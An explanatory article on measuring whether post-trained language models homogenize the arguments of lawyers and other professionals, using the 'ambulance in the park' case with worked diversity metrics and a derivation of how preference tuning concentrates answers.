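# Measuring whether post-trained language models narrow the range of arguments professionals produce

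## What post-training is and what a narrower range of arguments would mean

Post-training is everything a developer does to a large language model after building the base model, which is trained only to predict text. It makes the model helpful, safe or accurate enough for people to use, but it also tends to make the model's answers to the same question more alike. Lawyers, judges, analysts, consultants, scientists and journalists now draft with post-trained models, so researchers have begun to ask whether these professionals' arguments are becoming more alike too. Less variety in a chatbot's answers does not necessarily mean less variety in the briefs its users file, and even if the briefs become more alike, a court may still consider every interpretation it considered before.

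### From base model to assistant

A base model learns from a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or part of one). Given a question, it continues the text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on post-training, compares two models' responses to the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta, gave George W. Bush's name and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, gave only the name and the dates of Bush's two terms.

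Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first. Developers collect prompts with example answers and continue the next-token training on them, so the model learns to imitate the examples. OpenAI's InstructGPT, which established the recipe in 2022, used about 10,000 examples, mostly written by people, while Tülu 3 used about a million, mostly written by other models.

Preference tuning trains a model using judgments of whole answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and developers use these judgments to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers. The assistant then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the assistant directly on pairs of better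 and worse answers. Lambert says preference tuning teaches largely style, though he rejects the view that post-training as a whole is superficial. Researchers would have to measure whether preference tuning also changes which arguments a model offers.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the reward model used in RLHF with a program that checks the model's output. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes this check as comparing a mathematical answer with the known one or running the code. Such a program can check little of an answer to a contested legal question.

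The sequence is easiest to follow in Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers published the training data and intermediate versions. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes training a base model with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to produce a version that reasons step by step. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that the smaller of the two model sizes was trained on roughly 2.3 million SFT examples, 200,000 preference pairs and 105,000 reinforcement-learning prompts. Researchers can ask the version from each stage the same question and see at which stage the answers begin to converge.

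Few commercial models allow that. Leading developers do not publish full details, and according to Lambert, their recipes by 2026 involve many rounds of training. Some developers train a set of specialist models, then teach a single final model to reproduce their skills. Kimi K3 drew on nine such specialists. An outsider may be able to show that such a model's answers are narrow without being able to identify which stage narrowed them.

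### Arguments and interpretations: the ambulance at the park gate

A park has a rule against vehicles. Someone collapses inside, and an ambulance arrives at the gate. Is the ambulance a "vehicle" under the rule?

The rule goes back to a 1958 exchange between the legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Lon Fuller. Hart held that a general word has a core of settled meaning, which for "vehicle" plainly includes automobiles, and a penumbra of debatable cases, such as bicycles and roller skates. Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, replied that even the easy cases are easy only because everyone can see roughly what the rule is for, such as quiet or the safety of pedestrians. He asked what Hart would do with a working army truck that local patriots wanted to mount on a pedestal as a war memorial. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, points out that on one plausible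 understanding of the word, a thing that cannot move is no longer a vehicle.

The legal scholar Richard Fallon later considered whether a rule against vehicles in a park keeps out an ambulance. He would let it in because a reasonable person would not understand the words to cover a life-threatening emergency, much as "everyone is invited to the party" does not invite the whole world. *No ambulances in the park?*, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, agrees with the result but disputes his reasoning. The bloggers hold that the ambulance is a vehicle and that the words do cover it, but that a background norm about emergencies defeats the rule, as a common-law defence can defeat a statute. They add that a gatekeeper who let the ambulance in and then told the owner that no vehicles had entered that day would be lying.

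Three terms can now be fixed with this case:

- The *main argument* of a text is the overall claim it defends. Fallon and the bloggers share one: the ambulance should enter.
- A *sub-argument* is a reason, piece of evidence or qualification that the writer offers for the main argument. The party invitation is one, and so is the lying gatekeeper.
- An *interpretation* is a reading of a contested term, rule or body of evidence that a competent professional could defend. Here the two sides differ, since one reads the rule as leaving the ambulance out and the other reads it as including the ambulance, subject to a defence.

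These two texts agree on the outcome but interpret the rule differently, so counting only outcomes would miss a difference between them. That difference would matter if a legislature abolished the emergency defence, because the bloggers' reading would then exclude the ambulance while Fallon's would still admit it. A strict textualist could say instead that the rule excludes the ambulance, but that a gatekeeper is right to break the rule by letting it in. A follower of Fuller would ask about the rule's purpose, but the two purposes Fuller mentioned conflict here, because a siren disturbs the quiet while a rescue serves safety.

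Ordinary readers divide along similar lines. In *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park*, Struchiner, Hannikainen and de Almeida (2020) report four studies of how people apply rules. In one, 272 volunteers considered a restaurant's ban on dogs, which the owner had imposed to stop nuisance, and judged whether it applied to cases such as a taxidermied dog and a live dog so still that it passed for a toy. Across the four studies, people relied on both a rule's text and its purpose, but more on the text. Moral purpose affected their spontaneous judgments, and analytic conditions brought them closer to the text. Most of the volunteers in the dog study had no legal training, so it is evidence that sensible readers differ but little evidence of how widely lawyers do.

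A reading counts only if a competent professional could defend it, which excludes plain mistakes. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) draws a similar boundary. It uses "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a model settles on one meaning of a term that legitimately has several, and excludes words with several senses when only one is correct in context.

### Three places where the range can narrow

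The range of arguments can narrow in a model's own answers, in the combined writing of its users, and in the interpretations that an institution treats as available.

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, by Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, gives a small example of sameness in a model's own answers. Three responses to a request for a two-sentence story about a doctor and a close family member all open with a "Dr. Amelia", and in each the relative is elderly or ailing. The equivalent in the park example would be a model that was asked about the ambulance a hundred times and used Fallon's reading in every memo. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) separates this sameness within one model from sameness across different models. The distinction can matter to an office that hopes to restore variety by buying a second product.

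A narrow model's effect on its users' texts depends on how they use it. Suppose that 100 lawyers write about the ambulance, and that without help 60 would take Fallon's reading and 40 the bloggers'. A model produces Fallon's reading nine times in ten. If every lawyer files the model's first draft, the split moves to about 90 and 10. If only 20 do so and the other 80 write as they would have without help, the split is about 66 and 34, a shift that a small sample could easily miss. If all 100 would have taken Fallon's reading without help, filing the model's drafts would add an interpretation to the pool. Showing that a model narrows its users' arguments therefore requires comparing their texts with what they would have written without it. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of convergence among models, claims only that such convergence "may propagate into human expression".

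The range of arguments in a set of texts is an equally weak guide to the range an institution will consider. Even when the texts split 90 to 10 between two readings, both remain in circulation. A court can take up an interpretation from one brief, an old dissent or a treatise, and the interpretation stays available as long as somebody can raise it and get a serious hearing. The institution's range can also shrink while the texts stay just as varied. An appeal court may rule that ambulances are vehicles, settling the question for lower courts, while lawyers keep disagreeing in journals. Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that institutions settle meanings in this way all the time, usually through procedures with identifiable authors whose decisions others can contest or appeal.

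A model can also affect an institution directly, without first changing what many people write. The same researchers describe an Iowa school district that used ChatGPT in 2023 to comply with a law against library books that depict "sex acts". The district screened its catalogue with the model instead of reviewing each book by hand. A survey of what people in the district were writing would not have detected the change.

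### Variety of what, and across whom

The variety of arguments each person produces can increase while the variety across the group decreases. Suppose ten analysts each list two reasons for a forecast, with no repeats, so the group has twenty. With a model's help, each analyst lists four reasons, but all ten list the same four. Each analyst's range has doubled, while the group's has fallen from twenty to four. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes earlier experiments that found a milder version of this effect, in which people using ChatGPT each came up with more ideas but the group's ideas became more alike. Professionals who are asked whether a model broadens their thinking may therefore all honestly say yes, even if the group's range has narrowed.

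Wording can also become more uniform without arguments doing so. In August 2026 a team led by Zhivar Sourati of the University of Southern California published an analysis of more than 880,000 texts, including news articles, academic papers and political speeches. The team also had three models rewrite thousands of texts by people. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release on the study, rewriting cut the variation in writing complexity by between 21 and 50 per cent, yet in 87 per cent of cases the original and the rewritten text scored above 0.95 for similarity of meaning. However, the score covers a whole text, so a memo could lose its one important qualification and still score well.

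Outputs can also differ on the surface while sharing the same underlying problems. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studied systems in which several models work together on tasks such as writing code and screening job applicants. It repeated each trial ten times, with the usual randomness in the models' output. The code was written differently each time and the scores varied somewhat, but the same security flaws and hiring bias recurred, even when the system combined models from different developers. A tool that compared only surface features would have reported variety. Much existing research has some of this weakness. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* observes that studies have mostly measured diversity in words or ideas rather than in the structure of arguments.

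### The concern, and the case for convergence

Five months before the rewriting study appeared, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) set out the concern in its broadest form. They argue in *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* that models narrow human variety in language, perspective and reasoning. On their account, models learn the most frequent patterns in data that already over-represents dominant languages and viewpoints, and training for helpfulness and performance strengthens this tendency. Hundreds of millions of people then consult the same few systems, often accepting a suggestion because it seems good enough. What these people write influences how others write and becomes training data for later models, which reinforces the effect. They see the loss as collective because groups whose members reason differently solve problems better than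 groups chosen for individual ability.

They expect models to change standards as well as habits, and so to redefine "what counts as credible speech, correct perspective, or even good reasoning". That would affect even people who never use a chatbot. Sourati says in *AI may be making us think and write more alike*, a university news item by Grimmett, that he would feel pressure to conform if many people around him thought and spoke in a certain way.

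The paper, an opinion article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, bases its argument on other people's studies and presents no new data. Those studies are mostly about questionnaires, essays and creative tasks. In one, GPT-3.5 answered surveys of values 1,000 times, and its answers varied far less than those of human respondents. In another, people who wrote with a deliberately opinionated assistant drifted toward its view. Extending these findings to legal readings or scientific hypotheses is an inference, and Sourati and colleagues say that the field lacks long-term studies of how reliance on models affects reasoning. They also grant that too much diversity harms coordination and coherence, and that some standardization helps.

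Some variety in arguments should be removed. If three of ten memos on the ambulance rely on a repealed version of the park rule, and a model helps correct the error, the range of arguments narrows and the advice improves. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) makes the same point about toxicity, where developers want every answer to score close to zero.

Law has a further reason to welcome agreement, because like cases should be decided alike. If ambulances are admitted at the north gate but turned away at the south gate, a patient's chances depend on where she fell. Struchiner and colleagues set out the general argument for a shared textual reading, which is that people who disagree deeply about values can still tell what a clear rule requires and plan accordingly. Deciding by the text also takes less time and effort than weighing every case, and it may lead to fewer mistakes overall.

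Decisions can still be consistent when interpretations of a rule vary. Schauer recalls that umpires in baseball's American and National Leagues once applied different definitions of a strike, though the wording in their rule book was the same. An umpire who used the other league's definition would have faced criticism or a sanction, so players knew what to expect. An observer would have had to watch both leagues to count both interpretations.

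## Ways to count the different arguments in a set of texts

An office files ten briefs on the ambulance at the park gate before it adopts a language model, and ten more afterwards. Each brief defends one reading of the rule against vehicles. In this invented example, the readings divide as follows:

| Reading | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A. "Vehicle" does not reach a life-threatening emergency | 3 | 7 |
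| B. The ambulance is a vehicle, but an emergency defence defeats the rule | 2 | 2 |
| C. The rule exists for safety, which a rescue serves | 2 | 1 |
| D. The rule excludes the ambulance, but the gatekeeper should break it | 1 | 0 |
| E. The rule exists for quiet, so the ambulance stays out | 1 | 0 |
| F. The rule does not bind public services | 1 | 0 |

The narrowing is obvious here because somebody has already read and sorted the briefs. A researcher with thousands of unsorted texts has to decide how to extract the arguments, when two arguments match, and how to calculate a number from the matches, and each decision can change the result.

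### From texts to groups

In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) compared essays by people and by models on the same public debates. They used Gemini 3 Flash, a language model, to extract one main argument and a list of sub-arguments from each essay. One author checked 30 essays and found that all 30 main arguments and all 134 sub-arguments were in the text, and that no substantive sub-argument was missing.

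Yao (2026) used a different rule in *More Is Not More*, a study of the opinions models give when they simulate survey respondents. The extracting model kept judgments, stances and value claims, and dropped factual statements, procedural advice and hedges. Three runs on the same content gave nearly the same list (0.948 on a scale where 1 means identical), and human annotators accepted 98.2 per cent of the extractions in a sample of 398.

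Both extractors seem to follow their rules reliably, but the rules treat qualifications differently. Kim's team counts them as sub-arguments, while Yao's filter may delete them. The difference would matter to a lawyer, because the outcome of a case may depend on a qualification in a brief.

The next step is to decide which arguments are the same. Kim and colleagues had the model label each pair of arguments from the same debate as equivalent, strongly overlapping, weakly overlapping or different, and counted the first two labels as a match. The ten briefs in the example make 45 pairs. Before adoption, 5 pairs match (three among the A briefs, one among the B briefs and one among the C briefs). Afterwards, 22 match (21 among the A briefs and one among the B briefs).

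A judge that compares arguments in pairs may match one argument with a second, and the second with a third, but not the first with the third. Among the sub-arguments in *Argument Collapse*, when the model labelled the first and second equivalent, and the second and third equivalent, it also labelled the first and third equivalent 67.3 per cent of the time and never labelled them unrelated. Researchers who put every chain of matches into one group will therefore sometimes group arguments that the judge would not match directly.

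Human coders then check the labels. Raw agreement overstates their success because some of it is luck, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e is the share expected by chance. *Argument Collapse* reports that two of its authors labelled 100 pairs and agreed on 90 per cent of the match-or-no-match decisions, with a kappa of 0.80. This implies chance agreement of about 50 per cent, since (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80. They agreed on the exact label, out of four, 72 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.61. The model agreed with each of them on 93 per cent of the match-or-no-match decisions, slightly more often than they agreed with each other. This is good evidence that people and models can apply the written rules consistently, but practising lawyers might use different criteria to decide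 whether two arguments match.

### Measures that start from groups

Ecologists face a similar problem when they compare forests. A forest with ten species, one of which accounts for 95 per cent of the trees, is less diverse than a forest with ten equally common species. They therefore compute an effective number, which is the number of equally common species that would give the same diversity. The family of effective numbers known as Hill numbers has one formula, where p_i is the share of texts in group i:

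$$D_q = \left(\sum_i p_i^{\,q}\right)^{1/(1-q)}$$

The order q sets how much weight common groups receive. At q = 1 the formula has to be taken as a limit, which is the exponential of the Shannon entropy. For the briefs before adoption, the entropy is

−(0.3 ln 0.3 + 2 × 0.2 ln 0.2 + 3 × 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.361 + 0.644 + 0.691 = 1.696,

and e to the power 1.696 is 5.45. Afterwards it is

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.250 + 0.322 + 0.230 = 0.802,

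which gives 2.23. At q = 2, the Simpson version, the sum of squared shares is 0.09 + 2 × 0.04 + 3 × 0.01 = 0.20 before and 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54 after. The effective numbers are the reciprocals, 5.0 and 1.85.

| Order | Calculation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | number of groups | 6 | 3 |
| 1 (Shannon) | exponential of the entropy | 5.45 | 2.23 |
| 2 (Simpson) | 1 / sum of squared shares | 5.0 | 1.85 |
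| Infinity | 1 / largest share | 3.33 | 1.43 |

Low orders respond more to rare arguments, which suits an institution worried about losing minority readings, but they also respond more to mistakes about rare arguments. If a coder wrongly matches D with E in the earlier set, the number of groups falls by 17 per cent, the Shannon figure by 13 per cent (to 4.75) and the Simpson figure by 9 per cent (to 4.55).

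Effective numbers also depend on how many texts a researcher collects, since five briefs cannot contain more than five readings. Yao handles this with rarefaction, another technique from ecology, drawing random samples the size of the smallest set, computing the measure on each and averaging the results.

The unique rate of Kim and colleagues builds the correction into its formula. For a group of n arguments, it is the expected share with no match inside a random sample of m:

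$$U_m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\binom{n-1-d_i}{m-1}}{\binom{n-1}{m-1}}$$

Here d_i is the number of other arguments in the group that match argument i. The fraction is the chance that, when argument i is in the sample, none of the other m − 1 arguments in the sample matches it.

With ten briefs and samples of five, there are 126 ways to fill the other four places from the other nine briefs. Before adoption:

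- Each A brief has two matches, so 35 of the 126 ways avoid them, a chance of 0.278.
- Each B or C brief has one match, so 70 of the 126 ways avoid it, a chance of 0.556.
- D, E and F have no matches, so the chance is 1.

Before adoption, the unique rate is (3 × 0.278 + 4 × 0.556 + 3 × 1) / 10 = 0.61. After adoption, each A brief matches six of the other briefs and differs from only three, so any four companions include at least one match and its chance of being unique is 0. The rate falls to (7 × 0 + 2 × 0.556 + 1 × 1) / 10 = 0.21.

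Without the correction, an office could badly underestimate the change. Three of the ten earlier briefs have no match, a share of 0.30. If the office had collected only five later briefs, the expected share among them would be about 0.21, and the office might conclude that little had changed. On samples of equal size, the share falls from 0.61 to 0.21. For the same reason, unique rates computed with different values of m are not comparable.

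None of these figures depends on which arguments survive. Coverage does, because it is the share of a reference set's distinct arguments that another set also contains:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{distinct arguments in both sets}}{\text{distinct arguments in the reference set}}$$

The earlier briefs, used as the reference, defend six readings. The later briefs defend three of these, A, B and C, so coverage is 3/6, or 0.50. If the one brief for C had instead defended a reading found in neither set, every effective number and unique rate would stay the same, but coverage would fall to 2/6, or 0.33. Coverage ignores frequency, since a reading counts as covered whether one brief defends it or seven do. It also depends on the reference set, and ten old briefs may omit a reading that any treatise would include.

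Between-group diversity measures how much the arguments of one office, court or team differ from those of another. Yao subtracts the average diversity within two sets from the diversity of the two combined:

$$D_{\text{between}} = D(A \cup B) - w_A D(A) - w_B D(B)$$

The weights are each set's share of the texts. Yao uses the Vendi Score for D, but the Shannon effective number works the same way. Suppose the ten earlier briefs came from two offices. The north office filed three A and two B briefs, for an effective number of 1.96, and the south office filed the rest, for 3.79. The average is 2.87 and the combined figure is 5.45, so the between-office diversity is 2.58. After adoption, suppose the north office files four A and one B (1.65), and the south office files three A, one B and one C (2.59). The average is now 2.12 and the combined figure is 2.23, so the between-office diversity falls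 to 0.11 and the two offices' arguments hardly differ.

Chance produces some between-group diversity in small sets. If the north office had filed two of the earlier A briefs plus B, C and D, and the south office had filed A, B, C, E and F, the result would be 1.06, even though the offices shared the three most common readings. Yao estimated the amount due to chance by splitting opinions from a single experimental condition into random halves. About 30 per cent of the clusters in one half had no close match in the other, so Yao subtracts this chance level before reporting a difference.

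### Measures computed directly from text

Matching arguments in pairs becomes expensive as collections grow. Kim and colleagues needed 294,765 judgments of sub-argument pairs for 30 debates, which cost about 300 dollars. Many researchers therefore use measures that don't require grouping the arguments.

The simplest is distinct-n, the number of different n-grams (sequences of n words) divided by the total number:

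$$\text{distinct-}n = \frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-grams}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-grams}}$$

The share of two-word sequences in a set of texts that are distinct can be higher for two wordings of the same claim than for two contradictory claims. "The rule does not cover an ambulance" and "An ambulance is not covered by the rule" mean the same thing, but 11 of their 13 two-word sequences are distinct, for a score of 0.85. "The rule does not cover an ambulance" and "The rule does cover an ambulance" contradict each other, but only 7 of their 11 sequences are distinct, for a score of 0.64.

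Distinct-n also tends to fall as texts get longer, because common phrases recur. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) gives a version that corrects for length, expectation-adjusted distinct (EAD). It divides the number of different n-grams by the number expected if N of them were drawn at random from V possible ones:

$$\text{EAD-}n = \frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-grams}}{V\left[1-\left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{N}\right]}$$

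The correction handles length but still says nothing about meaning.

Embedding measures come closer to meaning. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, a vector, so that texts with similar content tend to have vectors pointing in similar directions. Mean pairwise distance averages one minus the cosine similarity over all pairs:

$$\text{MPD} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left(1-\cos(e_i,e_j)\right)$$

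If an embedding gave a similarity of exactly 1 to pairs of briefs in the same group and 0 to pairs in different groups, the mean distance would be the share of pairs in different groups, which is 40/45 = 0.89 before adoption and 23/45 = 0.51 after. Yao uses mean distance as the primary measure because it does not change much with sample size. Its weakness is that it rises less with each doubling of the number of arguments, so it is less sensitive to differences between diverse collections. In a large collection, two equally common arguments give about 0.50, four give 0.75 and eight give 0.88.

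Neither word counts nor distances record whether two texts disagree. Stasaski and Hearst (2022), in *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference*, used a classifier trained to decide whether one sentence entails a second, contradicts it or does neither. They compare every pair in both directions and add up the results:

$$\text{NLI diversity} = \sum_{i \neq j} s(i,j), \quad s = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{contradiction} \\ 0 & \text{neutral} \\ -1 & \text{entailment} \end{cases}$$

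A refined version replaces the 1 and −1 with the classifier's confidence. Suppose the classifier labels briefs in the same group as entailing each other, E as contradicting all the other briefs, and every other pair as neutral. The earlier set then has 18 contradictions and 10 entailments, for a score of 8. The later set has no contradictions and 44 entailments, for a score of −44. But the score measures disagreement more than variety, because ten briefs with ten different, compatible readings would score 0, below the earlier set, which has only six readings.

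A contradiction is also hard to interpret when both texts come from one model. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* found contradictions among a reasoning model's answers to contested questions, even though the wording of the answers had converged. It could not determine whether the model was representing several positions or being incoherent.

### The Vendi Score

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, extended effective numbers to texts that nobody has sorted. A user chooses a similarity function that gives 1 for identical texts, and puts the similarities of all n texts into an n-by-n matrix K. The score is the exponential of the entropy of λ_1 to λ_n, the eigenvalues of K/n:

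$$\text{VS} = \exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\right)$$

The eigenvalues sum to 1 and replace the group shares in the Shannon formula. When similarity is 1 within groups and 0 between them, the nonzero eigenvalues are the group shares. If the texts are sorted by group, K has square blocks of ones along the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A block of k rows has one eigenvalue equal to k, because multiplying the block by a column of k ones gives k times that column. Its other eigenvalues are zero, because its rows are identical.

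For the earlier briefs, the blocks have sizes 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1. Dividing these sizes by ten gives eigenvalues of 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, plus four zeros that add nothing to the entropy. The Vendi Score is therefore 5.45. The later briefs have nonzero eigenvalues of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, for a score of 2.23.

Real similarities fall between 0 and 1, which can shrink the measured effect. All twenty briefs concern the same ambulance, so an embedding might give 0.9 to briefs in the same group and 0.5 to briefs in different groups. The Vendi Score would then fall from 4.20 to 2.65, a drop of 37 per cent instead of 59 per cent for the same briefs. Yao repeated the mean-distance measurements with two other embedding models and found that the ranking of experimental conditions largely held, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.96. That supports comparisons made with one embedding, but gives less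 reason to trust the size of a fall or to compare scores across studies that used different embeddings.

The Vendi Score can also detect combinations that mean distance misses. For example, one set of four briefs might pair two conclusions with two grounds in every possible way, while in another set of four each ground always leads to its own conclusion, leaving two pairs of duplicates. If briefs that share one of the two features have a similarity of 0.5, the mean distance is 0.67 in both sets, but the Vendi Score is 2.83 for the first and 2.00 for the second.

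Like Hill numbers, Vendi scores come in different orders. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) recommends orders between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring diversity, because they are more sensitive to rare items. For detecting duplicates, it recommends the infinite order. It also recommends measuring quality separately, since a varied set can still be of poor quality.

### How fine the groups should be

The same twenty briefs can show a large effect, a small one or none, depending on how finely a researcher groups them. Grouping them by reading gives a Shannon effective number of 5.45 for the ten earlier briefs and 2.23 for the ten later ones. Grouping them by outcome gives a smaller drop, from 1.38 to 1.00, because nine of the earlier briefs would admit the ambulance and one would keep it out, while all ten later briefs would admit it. If two briefs had to share every step of their reasoning to count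 as the same, each might form its own group, and the effective number would then be 10 for both sets.

Fine grouping can also show a narrowing that coarser grouping does not. Suppose ten lawyers each defend reading A in their own way, and later file ten model drafts that defend it in nearly identical terms. The count falls from ten to one if only near-identical defenses are grouped together, but stays at one if texts are grouped by reading. The office has lost variety in how its lawyers explain the reading, but it has not lost an interpretation.

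Kim and colleagues report results for two matching thresholds. When strong overlap counted as a match, 41.0 per cent of people's sub-arguments were unique, against 9.1 per cent of the models'. When only equivalence counted, the figures were 94.9 and 60.6 per cent. The gap in percentage points is similar, but people's rate is more than four times the models' under the first threshold and about one and a half times under the second. A headline that gave only the ratio would therefore depend heavily on the choice of threshold, which few readers would notice.

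### Choosing a measure for the task

The right level of detail depends on what the text is for. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* sorts requests into eight types and defines a meaningful difference for each. Answers to a factual question with one correct answer should not vary. Answers to a mathematical problem should agree on the result but may differ in method, and advice may differ in viewpoint. A law office handles several of these types of request. Ten memos on when a limitation period expires should agree, but ten memos on a contested term may reasonably defend different readings.

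The same work includes a small test with 22 annotators. Half of them judged whether pairs of answers differed meaningfully, without seeing the eight definitions. Over 105 pairs, the correlation with that group's majority verdict was 0.28 for a measure based on how well the texts compress together, 0.63 for vocabulary measures, 0.78 for embedding distance, and 0.90 to 0.94 for model judges given the definition for the relevant task. These results support telling a judge what kind of difference matters, though each task type had only 15 pairs and all the answers came from one model, GPT-4o.

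*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* computes diversity twice for tasks with checkable answers, once over all answers and once over only the correct ones, so that mistakes don't count as variety in the second figure. Researchers can do the same with briefs by having a professional remove the indefensible ones before the second calculation. If F were indefensible, removing it would lower the earlier set's effective number from 5.45 to 4.59, and the fall to 2.23 would still be large.

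### How well the measures match human judgment

How well a measure performs depends on the kind of variety in the test. Stasaski and Hearst used two existing collections of chat replies. In the first, people wrote sets of replies with varied wording and either similar or different content. Distinct-n had a correlation of only 0.34 with the intended diversity of content, compared with 0.59 for an embedding measure, 0.62 for the confidence-weighted contradiction score and 0.63 for human ratings. The last three are too close to rank. In the second collection, a model wrote the replies at settings that varied how random the text was. Distinct-n reached 0.89 on this collection, above the human ratings at 0.81, while the contradiction score fell to 0.44. Briefs drafted with a model could resemble the first collection, because post-trained models can keep their vocabulary varied while the meaning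 of their text becomes more similar.

Word-based measures also give high scores to nonsense. Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, tested 12 measures on sets of short sentences about everyday situations. Randomly shuffling the words in each sentence raised the average distinct-4 score from 93.0 to 99.9 per cent. For sentences written by GPT-4 Turbo, a measure of word overlap identified the more diverse of two sets 48 per cent of the time, which is about chance, while a Vendi Score based on embeddings did so 81 per cent of the time. But on one of two further datasets, the two kinds of measure did equally well.

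The standard in that test was a model, GPT-4o. Its choices matched those of five trained annotators about 81 per cent of the time, and the annotators agreed only moderately among themselves, with a kappa of 0.45. Text quality may be one reason such judgments are difficult. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), three people rated sets of five stories. One training method produced stories rated 1.8 out of 5 for quality. The readers' diversity ranking of the methods was consistent with the automatic results, but they scored this method lower relative to the others than the automatic measure did. The paper suggests that people hesitate to call bad stories diverse.

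Models used as judges have similar trouble. In *One Model, Many Modes* (2026), five of them rated the diversity of 95 sets of ten answers. Their agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, was 0.39 for diversity and 0.59 for quality. In the same paper, a model judge's diversity ratings, embedding distance and word overlap correlated moderately with one another (0.55 to 0.67) across 60 combinations of model, task and method. Each measure gave almost the same results on two random halves of the prompts, so they disagreed because they measure different things, not because of noise.

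People and models seem to agree more often on whether two arguments match than on how diverse a whole set is. The comparison is rough because the studies used different texts and statistics, but it supports using measures built from pairwise judgments, such as the unique rate.

A measure that matches human ratings can still miss a pattern that the raters weren't asked about. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a paper at a 2026 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, found that the emotional arcs and types of opening in stories became more uniform even when developers used post-training methods designed to preserve diversity. Researchers had judged those methods by words and embeddings. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) similarly criticizes such measures for not specifying which properties of a story are worth preserving. In a legal brief, the equivalent properties might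 be the kind of authority the lawyer relies on, or whether the argument starts from the facts or from the rule. To find out whether briefs are converging on these features, a researcher has to code for them directly.

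## Why preference tuning could concentrate a model's answers

Preference tuning could lead a model to give the same answer almost every time, even when only a modest majority of raters prefer it. The usual training objective rewards answers that raters prefer and penalizes changes to the model, but at common settings the penalty is too weak to preserve a minority view.

### Reward, penalty and the best compromise

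Let π₀(y) be the probability that the model gives answer y before preference tuning, π(y) the probability afterwards, and r(y) the reward. RLHF looks for the probabilities π that maximize

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if every answer keeps its old probability and grows as the new probabilities move away from the old ones. Developers include the divergence because reward models are imperfect, and a model trained on reward alone could drift into bad text that happens to score well. The coefficient β sets how heavily the divergence is penalized.

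The solution is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\exp\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. To check this, solve the formula for the reward, which gives r(y) = β ln(π\*(y)/π₀(y)) + β ln Z, and put that into the objective. The π₀ terms cancel, leaving

$$\beta \ln Z \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}$$

The first term is fixed. The remaining sum is the KL divergence from π\*, which is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*, so no other set of probabilities does better.

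The tuned probability of an answer is proportional to its probability before tuning times exp(reward/β). If β is large, the exponential is close to 1 for every answer and the model barely changes, but if β is small, a slight advantage in reward multiplies an answer's probability many times. Slocum and colleagues note that DPO has the same optimum.

### How 60 per cent becomes 98 per cent

Suppose a model is equally likely to defend reading A of the park rule (the word "vehicle" does not reach an emergency) or reading B (the ambulance is a vehicle, but a defence applies), and 60 per cent of raters prefer A. Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which links rewards to choices:

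$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}}$$

A 60/40 split implies a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405. After tuning, the odds of A against B are exp(0.405/β), or 1.5^(1/β).

| β | Odds of A against B | Share of answers giving A | Effective number of readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% | 1.96 |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 69% | 1.85 |
| 0.1 | 57.7 | 98.3% | 1.09 |
| 0.01 | 4 × 10¹⁷ | almost 100% | 1.00 |

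Slocum and colleagues say β usually ranges from 0.01 to 0.1. At 0.1, a reading that 40% of raters prefer appears in fewer than 2% of answers.

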